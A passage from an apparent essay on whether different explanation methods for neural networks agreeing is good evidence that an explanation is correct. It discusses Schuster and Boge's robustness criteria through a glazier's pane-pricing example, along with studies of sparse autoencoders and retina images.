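The condition on different cases causes another difficulty. The explanation "because the area is 12 square feet" is useful because it covers both the 2-by-6 and the 3-by-4-foot pane, but under a strict reading of method robustness, this is a fault. The relaxed version helps only if such matches are rare. A better solution is to let *d*′ depend mainly on the output, so that panes with the same price count as similar. Schuster and Boge also allow distances based on meaning, so one could compare panes by area, but that would assume that area explains the price.

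Some earlier experiments resemble these tests. Retraining a sparse autoencoder on the same language model tests method robustness, and many features fail to recur. Heap and colleagues based their comparison of trained and random language models on the test by Adebayo and colleagues.

The retina studies come closer to explanatory robustness. Three methods identified the optic disc as a source of information about sex: heatmaps, covering parts of the photograph, and a network restricted to small patches. But the studies used different networks, so their agreement shows at most a difference between men's and women's photographs. They also agreed only on the location, not on which feature of the disc carries the information.

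Schuster and Boge describe their paper as purely conceptual and acknowledge that consistency does not ensure correctness. The studies they cite show that failing the criteria is a reason to distrust an explanation, but nobody has yet shown how well meeting them predicts that an explanation is correct. Schuster and Boge suggest testing this on benchmarks where the correct explanation is known.

With inferred features, every method could agree and be wrong. If all the glazier's panes were square, a larger perimeter would always go with a larger area, and several methods might agree that the network prices by perimeter. Finding the mistake would take a new test case, like the further experiments Boge and Mosig ask for, rather than another method applied to the same panes. A 2-by-6-foot pane would be enough, because it has the same perimeter as a 4-by-4-foot pane, but the network prices it at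 £17 and the square pane at £21.
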